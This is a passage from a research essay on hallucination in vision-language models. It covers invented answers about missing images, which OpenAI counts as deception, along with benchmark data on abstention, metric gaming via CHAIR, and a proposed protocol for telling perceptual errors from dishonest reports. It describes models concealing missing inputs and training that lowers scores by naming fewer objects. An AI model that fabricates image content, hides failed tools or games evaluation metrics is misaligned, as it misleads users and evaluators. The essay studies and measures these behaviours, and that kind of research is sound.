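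*Mirage Probes* proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without using visual representations. In the other, it forms a false image internally and answers as if it were looking at it. The researchers suggest that the second kind is common on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini classified 98 percent of the questions with mirage-like answers as requiring the image, compared with 58 percent on MMMU-Pro and 50 percent on MedXpertQA.

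They also measured how much the text of a question helps a model find the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here *a*\* is the correct answer, *Q* is the question, and *Q* with the empty-set sign is the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, the question text made the correct answer less probable on average, so the researchers conclude that the model must be getting its answers from a false image rather than from the text.

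However, a language prior can also favour a wrong answer, as it did when LLaVA counted seven dwarfs in a picture of six. A negative score therefore shows only that the text didn't favour the correct answer. The text may still have determined the model's answer. If the two kinds used different internal signals, mirages should also have been easier to detect once the questions were separated by whether they required the image. When the researchers did this for MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes were still right only 58 to 61 percent of the time.

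The researchers call the division a hypothesis and leave the causal test to others. One such test would train a probe to detect lamps in real photographs, then apply it while the model describes a lamp without a photograph. If the probe found the same pattern before the model wrote "lamp", and removing that pattern changed the description, the model would have been using something like a false image.

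The result would matter for the question of honesty. A model that forms a false internal image and describes it resembles a patient with Anton syndrome who mistakes mental images for sight, because its report at least matches something internal. If the model only continues a pattern in the text, the words "the image shows" don't match even an internal image.

### How OpenAI classifies missing images

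OpenAI treats an invented answer about a missing image as a form of deception, on the ground that the response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For GPT-5, the company took CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and removed all the charts. It ran similar tests with web tools that didn't work and coding tasks that the model couldn't complete. These are the percentages of responses that it classified as deceptive:

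| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87 | 9 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 Thinking to admit failure on the same three kinds of problem. It also tested the model on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable or rest on false premises, where the rate of correct abstention rose only from 44 to 53 percent. The training may have taught the model to recognise particular situations more than to admit ignorance in general.

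The improvement didn't last. OpenAI repeated the missing-chart test for GPT-5.2 Thinking, this time counting whether the model attempted an answer. Some prompts had strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", and others were more lenient. The figures are again percentages:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing charts, lenient format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
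| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Real traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

OpenAI says that the strict prompts created a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instructions. This can explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by 20 points with the lenient format. The format rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so a model can follow most instructions and still point out that there is no chart.

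It is debatable whether a bare "7" is deceptive. When the user demands an integer, the model has no permitted way to report that the chart is missing. If the model writes in its reasoning that the chart is missing and 7 is a guess, but leaves this out of its answer, the answer fits OpenAI's definition of deception. If the reasoning contains no mention of the missing chart, or describes an invented one, the answer may match the reasoning. Counting every attempted answer as deception treats these cases as the same.

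OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of deception towards users, one with coding tasks and one with an unavailable search tool. Neither uses images, and the card's separate image tests check for disallowed content. In the search test, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing tool in 1.6 percent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 77.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A missing image is a similar situation, but the search result doesn't show how the model would handle it, since GPT-5.2 rarely hid the failure of its browsing tools yet answered most of the questions about missing charts.

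OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If this continues, deception will become harder to identify by comparing a model's answer with its reasoning.

### Images that cannot answer the question

An image can be present and still not contain the answer. In MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues collected 12,158 questions of this kind about 2,334 pictures, most of them from COCO. Their examples for a picture of elephants show the four types:

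| Type | Example | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on outside context | Why the elephants have gathered by the water | 3,122 |
| False premise | A question that assumes a blizzard in a snowy tundra | 2,623 |
| Subjective or philosophical | Whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings | 3,983 |
| Vague description | A question about "the thing", with nothing to show which thing | 2,430 |

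The 28 models declined to answer 21.3 percent of the questions on average. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often, at 55.3 percent, and QVQ-72B least often, at 7.4 percent. Larger models were only slightly more likely to decline (a correlation of 0.46).

These rates are lower than they would be for a random set of unanswerable questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only the candidate questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. The five included Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and QVQ-72B, so the benchmark partly consists of questions that some of the tested models had already failed.

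The question types also differ in whether answering them is dishonest. Most models declined fewer than 5 percent of the subjective questions, but a model that says a picture of elephants evokes the unity of nature is giving an opinion, not inventing evidence. Answering a question with a false premise is much closer to object hallucination, because a model that explains how the elephants are coping with the blizzard has accepted a blizzard that isn't in the picture. In the overall refusal rate, both answers count as equally dishonest.

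Zhu and colleagues also damaged 250 of the pictures and asked five models the same questions again. The models didn't reliably decline more often when the pictures were worse. Adding random noise generally made them decline less often, and reducing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that noise leaves enough visible structure to give a false impression of understanding, whereas low contrast hides the details and sometimes leads a model to decline.

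### Why training can reward a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains, even when the question is about a chart that isn't there.

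A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess becomes

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score in three cases where the image is missing. The last uses GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA without images:

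| Case | *p* | No penalty | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number from a chart | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.19 | −0.90 |
| Picking one of five options at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Picking one of five options with clues from the text | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

Training a model with the first kind of scoring reinforces its habit of answering. This fits OpenAI's view that training can teach a model to sound more certain than its reasoning justifies.

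A penalty alone may not be enough when an image is missing, because with text clues and the lower threshold, guessing still raises the expected score. A program that checks only the answer letter also gives the same score to "The image clearly shows C" and "There is no image, but C seems most likely", although the second answer is honest and useful.

*Truthful AI* defines a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little pressure towards truth. The choice of C is under some pressure to be true, since only correct answers earn points. The accompanying description of the image may be under none if nobody checks it. By this definition, the invented description is closer to a lie than the guess is, provided that training also favours such descriptions, perhaps because people rate them highly.

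### What abstention training changes

The opposite kind of reward teaches models to abstain. Zhu and colleagues trained three open models on pairs of responses to unanswerable questions, in which the preferred response was honest and the other came from the models being tested. To keep the models from refusing everything, half of the training data came from a separate set. The researchers tried several training methods. These are the results for one of them, ORPO, before and after training:

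| Model | Questions declined (percent) | Quality of reasons (out of 10) | MMMU accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.9 → 97.5 | 7.0 → 3.7 | 50.9 → 47.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 13.1 → 96.7 | 5.1 → 3.6 | 53.2 → 52.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 14.3 → 96.9 | 6.5 → 4.3 | 42.3 → 41.1 |

Accuracy on MMMU, a general test of answering questions about images, fell slightly, so the models declined far more often without any sign that they had become better at using images. The missing charts are even clearer evidence. Better perception can't explain why the rate fell from 87 percent for o3 to 9 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, because there was nothing to see. The two models differ in more than their abstention training, but the natural explanation is that GPT-5 Thinking is more disposed to report a missing input.

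The lower scores for reasons suggest that this disposition can be shallow. With ORPO, all three models' average scores fell in the range that Zhu and colleagues use for reasons that are missing, vague or inconsistent with the picture. A model might learn to write "I can't answer this" in response to a certain style of question, without working out what the picture lacks. DPO, another method based on pairs of responses, led to better reasons. With DPO, InternVL2.5-2B declined 89.5 percent of the questions, and the score for its reasons rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.8.

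If a model starts to report missing images after training, that doesn't show it was hiding their absence before. Training could have produced the change in at least two ways. The model may already have registered that there was no image and then learned to say so, or it may have had no usable sign of the absence until training taught it to check. Only the first would mean that the earlier model had failed to express something it had registered, and even that wouldn't show an intention to deceive.

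A version of MASK could help to separate the two. Before abstention training, researchers could ask a model in neutral words whether the conversation contains an image, then ask the usual question about the missing chart in a fresh conversation. If the model reliably answered "no" to the first question but described a chart in reply to the second, that would show it could already notice the missing image before the training. To show that it also noticed while describing the chart, researchers would need to find the same internal sign of a missing image in both runs.

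## What CHAIR and POPE scores can show about honesty

CHAIR and POPE both compare a model's statements with a list of what is in the photograph, so they measure truthfulness. They can't measure honesty by themselves, because neither calculation includes what the model believes. To decide whether a model hid something or never noticed it, researchers also need evidence of what the model registered.

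A dishonest answer can raise a model's POPE score. Suppose a model detects no mouse on a desk but answers "yes" when asked if there is one, because users seem to like agreement. If a mouse is half hidden behind the laptop, POPE counts the answer as correct.

### How three different models could get the same score

A model that answers "yes" for 45 of 50 present objects and 15 of 50 absent ones has an accuracy of 80 percent. Its 15 hallucinations could have different causes. A model with poor vision might represent a dark pebble on the desk as a computer mouse and report it faithfully. One with good vision might say there is a mouse because desks with keyboards usually have one. A third might register every time that the object is missing but say "yes" because its training rewarded agreeable answers. All three would have the same POPE accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and yes-rate. If they also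 named the same objects in their captions, their CHAIR scores would match too.

Doing worse on POPE's adversarial questions does not necessarily mean that a model relies on priors. These questions ask about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture. An encoder can learn the same associations from its training images, so a model that misperceives may also do worse on them. A model that misreports what it sees might too, if it mostly misreports when a false answer is plausible enough to escape notice.

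### Sensitivity and response bias

POPE's counts contain more information than its accuracy figure. Psychologists analyse yes/no answers with signal detection theory, which assumes that each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for the object. The evidence is noisy but tends to be stronger when the object is there. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, known as the criterion. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people fail to notice, give the usual formulas:

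$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H*, the hit rate, is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes". *F*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of absent objects for which it answers "yes", so every false alarm on POPE is a hallucination. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal distribution. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

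The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the answers separate present from absent objects, and it is 0 if they don't separate them at all. The response bias *c* is negative if the answers lean towards "yes" and positive if they lean towards "no". Two models with the same accuracy can differ in both:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80 percent | 1.68 | 0.00 |
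| Model B | 0.98 | 0.38 | 80 percent | 2.36 | −0.87 |

Model B hallucinates almost twice as often as model A, although it is better at telling present objects from absent ones. If model B's criterion moved to the neutral point and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise to 88 percent. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) likewise describes hallucination as a result of either missing knowledge or a criterion that is too liberal. Some researchers already report both numbers, as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) does for questions about whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

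The distinction also explains some supposed cures for hallucination. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* gives accuracies and yes-rates for VCD, a contrastive decoding method that uses a noisy copy of the picture. Since half of POPE's questions are about present objects, we can work out the other columns:

| Questions and method | Accuracy (percent) | Yes-rate (percent) | False-alarm rate (percent) | *d′* | *c* |
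|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 2.1 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 7.8 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy decoding | 80.9 | 54.0 | 23.1 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 35.3 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often on both the COCO and GQA questions. On COCO, where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely, this raised its accuracy but more than tripled its hallucination rate. On GQA, where the model was already biased towards "yes", it lowered accuracy. VCD didn't improve sensitivity on either set.

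*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reports that adding one constant in favour of "yes" to LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on every question raised its POPE accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 percent, more than any of the three contrastive methods in the study did. The constant contains no information about any picture, and pushing answers towards "yes" can't remove any hallucinations.

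The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. Cacioli tested three text-only models on factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) and found clearly unequal variation in all of them. When the variation is unequal, a change of criterion alone can alter *d′*, so the fall from 2.75 to 2.46 on the COCO questions isn't good evidence that VCD made the model worse at telling present objects from absent ones.

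### The lamp questions in these terms

In the lamp experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" in all 39 cases of each kind, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the total, which makes each rate 39.5/40, or 0.9875. This gives a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −2.24.

For a choice between two objects, the formula for sensitivity is

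$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{share correct})$$

LLaVA gave exactly the expected answer in 75 of 78 choices, for a *d′* of about 2.5, or about 3.2 if "Dalmatian" also counts as correct for a dog. The model could therefore distinguish present from absent objects well with this form of question, even though its answers to the other form did not distinguish them.

The *d′* of zero is less certain than it looks, because a model with a *d′* of 2.5 would also say "yes" 78 times out of 78 if its criterion were low enough, at a *c* of about −3.5. The answers alone can't distinguish such a strong bias toward "yes" from a decision made without using the picture. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" is more informative, because it can vary even when the answer doesn't. In the lamp experiment, this gap was nearly the same for present and absent objects, which suggests that little of the visual evidence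 affected the decision.

The model's lean isn't fixed either. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reports that, on 9,000 standard POPE questions, the same model answered "yes" for 3,453 of 4,500 present objects and 257 of 4,500 absent ones. That gives a *d′* of 2.31 and a *c* of 0.42, a clear lean towards "no". The difference may come from the choice of objects, or from the wording and order of the lamp prompts.

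### Why a lean towards "yes" does not prove dishonesty

A lean may simply reflect the cost of each kind of error. A smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast because its makers would rather have several false alarms than one missed fire. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best criterion is

$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}, \qquad \beta = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

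On POPE, present and absent objects are equally common and both errors count equally, so β is 1 and the best *c* is 0. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, an observer with LLaVA's sensitivity of 2.31 should have a *c* of about −1. It would then say "yes" for 98 percent of present objects and 44 percent of absent ones. POPE would count many hallucinations, even though the observer was following a sensible rule. Its answers could still mislead a user who didn't know the rule and took "yes" to mean that the object was probably there.

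People can also do better on a forced choice than their yes/no answers suggest. Nartker and colleagues asked participants to judge which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared unexpectedly beside the cross. Afterwards, 28.6 percent said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When the researchers told this group there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6 percent chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

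In a later experiment that included trials without an extra object, participants as a group leaned towards "no", with a *c* of 0.45. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people answer cautiously, perhaps because they aren't sure that what they saw counts as unusual. LLaVA leaned far more strongly in the lamp experiment, and towards "yes", but the human case shows that someone can have usable evidence and give an answer that doesn't reflect it without lying.

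The term "response bias" can also mislead, because the bias may begin in perception. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, a paper on training animals in perception tasks, points out that an animal's choices can shift because of how it perceives the stimulus or how it decides, and that a simple two-choice task can't separate the two. Similarly, an encoder that gave every living room slightly lamp-like vectors would push all answers about lamps towards "yes". This would change *c* even though the language model was reporting its input correctly.

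A negative *d′* means that a model says "yes" more often for absent objects than for present ones. This looks more suspicious, because a model that reliably registered the truth and always said the opposite would produce the same pattern. Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026) that a bias can't produce it, because a bias shifts the answers for present and absent objects in the same direction. The evidence behind the answers must favor "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present.

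But even a negative *d′* can have innocent causes. Laubrock asked language models whether negated geographic statements were true. One base model, Apertus 1.5 8B, had a *d′* of −0.88, although a probe perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones. A second probe, trained on simple statements without negation, made the same reversal, which suggests that the model's answers depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected its answers. Occasional lying would be even harder to detect, because a few false answers among many true ones would lower *d′* only slightly, as poor vision does.

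### Errors in POPE's labels

A POPE score can also be wrong because some of the official answers are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the 500 COCO photographs behind POPE. They found that 9.3 percent of the official "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for instance, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7 percent of the official "no" answers were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background.

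Because the errors are mostly false "yes" labels, models that say "yes" easily score too high on the original test. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and re-ranked 17 open models. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place, and InternVL2.5-78B, which said "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second.

Their counts also allow a comparison of two models with almost the same original accuracy and opposite leanings:

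| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma2-10B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original labels | 87.6 percent | 87.8 percent |
| False-alarm rate, original labels | 20.7 percent | 2.8 percent |
| *d′* and *c*, original labels | 2.56 and −0.46 | 2.69 and 0.56 |
| False-alarm rate, corrected labels | 20.6 percent | 3.0 percent |
| *d′* and *c*, corrected labels | 3.66 and −1.01 | 3.08 and 0.34 |
| F1, corrected labels | 88.2 percent | 92.0 percent |

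InternVL hallucinated about seven times as often as PaliGemma on both versions. With the corrected labels, it has the lowest F1 of all 17 models but a higher *d′* than PaliGemma. That *d′* is imprecise because InternVL missed only about three of 1,180 present objects on average, so a few more misses would lower it noticeably. Still, a model can rank last because of its criterion rather than poor perception.

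Wrong labels matter even more when studying individual errors. If 1.7 percent of the "no" labels are wrong, about 76 of the 4,500 questions with that label concern objects that are in the image. As many as 30 percent of LLaVA's 257 apparent hallucinations could therefore be correct answers.

### What CHAIR rewards

CHAIR doesn't count invented objects outside COCO's 80 categories, and *OVFact* (2025) notes that a model can also improve its score by mentioning no objects. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a model trained to lower its CHAIR score can learn to do this. Their reward also counts how many of the objects in the picture the caption mentions.

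Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of a common improvement in CHAIR scores comes from saying less. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions that developers had trained on pairs of better and worse responses. CHAIR-i fell from 14.4 percent to between 3.4 and 12.1 percent, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures, down from 80.5 percent to between 65.1 and 76.2 percent. The captions were still 75 to 93 words long, compared with 90 for the original model, so a check on length would have missed most of the change.

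Lee then made the original model end its captions earlier, until they covered as many objects as those of each trained version. For three of the versions, this alone reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in CHAIR-i. The best of them, RLAIF-V, kept 4.3 points of its 11-point improvement when coverage was equal on the main set of photographs. Its training made its captions more reliable, but most of the gain came from naming fewer objects. This resembles a stricter criterion for naming objects more than better vision, and CHAIR does not penalize a model for leaving out an object it has registered.

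CHAIR also penalises models for expressing doubt. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* examined captions by five models and found that CHAIR counted as hallucinations 49 to 59 percent of hedged mentions, such as "possibly a remote control", and 30 to 68 percent of negated ones, such as "no cars are visible". THRONE, a newer test in which a language model judges what a caption implies, handled most negations correctly but still counted 55 to 62 percent of hedged mentions as hallucinations. Developers could therefore improve a model's score by training it to hedge less, which would make it less honest about its uncertainty without reducing how often it hallucinates.

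### Abstention and weakened evidence

POPE gives no credit for "I can't tell", so a model that is unsure has nothing to lose by guessing. Adding that option may not be enough to stop the guessing. Lan and colleagues let seven open models answer "unknown" to POPE's questions. LLaVA-1.5 never did, even when there was no image. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B could withhold an answer, since they chose "unknown" for 78 and 81 percent of pictures under heavy noise. But neither ever chose it when the image was missing, which is the most obvious reason to do so.

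Lan and colleagues also tested how much of the picture the models needed. When they randomly deleted 75 percent of the image tokens, LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy fell by only about 3 percent. Blacking out 75 percent of the picture lowered accuracy more, but all seven models still answered 76 to 81 percent of the questions correctly. Without any image, accuracy fell to between 50 and 57 percent, so the models depended on the picture as a whole.

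A vision-language model's "yes" to a question about an object does not always depend on seeing that object. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" for 97 percent of present objects, for 87 percent after researchers covered the object's exact shape in black, and for 71 percent after they covered a whole rectangle around it. A black silhouette can still reveal what the object is, so a better test is to replace the object with an unrelated one. LLaVA-1.5 still said "yes" for 63 percent of the replaced objects, and five other models did so for 27 to 50 percent.

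Models probably reach some of their correct "yes" answers on POPE by inferring the object from its surroundings. If a model answers that it can see a baseball glove because there is a baseball player in the picture, it gets full credit whenever there is a glove. The answer is right about the glove but wrong about how the model detected it, and we can't tell this from the score.

### What the scores do support

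CHAIR and POPE are still useful for comparing models' reliability. A fair comparison uses the same photographs and prompt for every model, corrected labels, separate rates for hits and false alarms, and, for captions, a measure of coverage. Based on such a comparison, a user who needs a model that invents few objects could reasonably prefer PaliGemma2-10B to InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, whatever the cause of InternVL's errors.

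Human ratings give CHAIR some further support. Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions by five systems and compared the ratings with automatic scores. Taking CHAIR into account raised CIDEr's correlation with the human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. The gain is small, but it suggests that CHAIR measures something people care about that CIDEr misses.

The tests also give researchers errors to study. Each false "yes" on POPE comes with a photograph, a question and an object, so researchers can repeat the question under other conditions.

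### A proposed protocol for classifying an error

The proposed protocol below combines tests that researchers have mostly used separately. It applies them to each false "yes" on POPE after two people have confirmed that the object is absent.

1. Ask again as a forced choice between the absent object and a present one, in both orders. The present object should be small or partly hidden, because a large dog would make the choice too easy. Then offer two absent objects and allow "neither".
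2. Remove the image and repeat the original question. Then use another picture of the same kind of scene, also without the object.
3. Restore the original picture and allow the model to answer "I can't tell".
4. Vary the reward for answering. State different penalties for wrong answers, then describe situations in which someone would gain from a "yes" or from a "no".
5. Read the model's internal state during the original false answer, then change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes.

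Asking several questions about the same picture can reveal more than asking just one. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, an earlier version of the animal study, explains that researchers can separate a perceptual bias from a decision bias by using two or more conditions, if they know how the biases in those conditions relate. A typical vision encoder doesn't receive the question, so its output is the same in steps 1, 3 and 4, and any change in the answer must arise later in the model.

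Step 2 extends a comparison in *NoLan*, which found that LLaVA's answers with and without the image were more alike when the model was wrong. Removing the image tests for expectations that come from the text. It also removes the scene, so the second picture is needed to test for expectations that come from the scene. If the model no longer answers "yes" in either test, something particular to the original photograph probably caused that answer, as the papayas did at the fruit stand.

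A change in the answers in step 4 doesn't by itself show that the model is lying. Laubrock told models how common each correct answer was, and most post-trained models shifted their answers more than this information justified. A stated penalty could similarly shift answers to all questions. A false "yes" would be more suspicious if the model gave it only when someone stood to gain from it, and still answered the neutral question correctly.

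In step 5, the probe and the answers should be compared on the same measure. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, a probe on an early layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model scored a random present object above a random absent one 95.8 percent of the time. The model's own answers had a *d′* of 2.31, which corresponds to 94.9 percent on that measure, so the probe result is little evidence of hidden knowledge. Researchers should also use more than one kind of measurement. Wang and Lai found that risk-of-error rankings from their probe and from the model's separate answers about an object had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.76, and that none of the signals behind the probe was strong for every model.

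These patterns would favour different explanations:

| Explanation | Forced choice | Image removed or replaced | "I can't tell" allowed | Reward varied | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | Often picks the absent object | "Yes" disappears | Rarely chosen | Little change | Object appears present |
| Prior from text or scene | Usually picks the present object | "Yes" remains without the image or in similar scenes | Sometimes chosen | Little change | Weak evidence for the object |
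| General lean towards "yes" | Picks the present object | "Yes" remains for almost any object | Hard to predict | All answers shift together | Sign of absence with little effect |
| Dishonest report | Picks the present object | Model says there is no image, or "no" for the new picture | Avoided when a definite answer pays | False "yes" follows the benefit | Sign of absence that the model uses |

No single column is enough. A general lean and a dishonest report give the same result on the forced choice, and might also do so on a simple probe. The lamp experiment filled in roughly those two columns. LLaVA said "yes" whether or not the object was there, and the prompt offered no benefit for a false answer, so a general lean is the better explanation there. Varying the reward would test this directly. Real errors may also have mixed causes, as when the model takes a vague shape for a mouse only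 because it is on a desk.

Researchers would also need to run the same steps on questions the model answered correctly. If they test only errors, some of those errors will have come from chance features of the wording, and the model would correct some of these on any second attempt. Without the comparison, ordinary variation between prompts could look like knowledge the model had held back.
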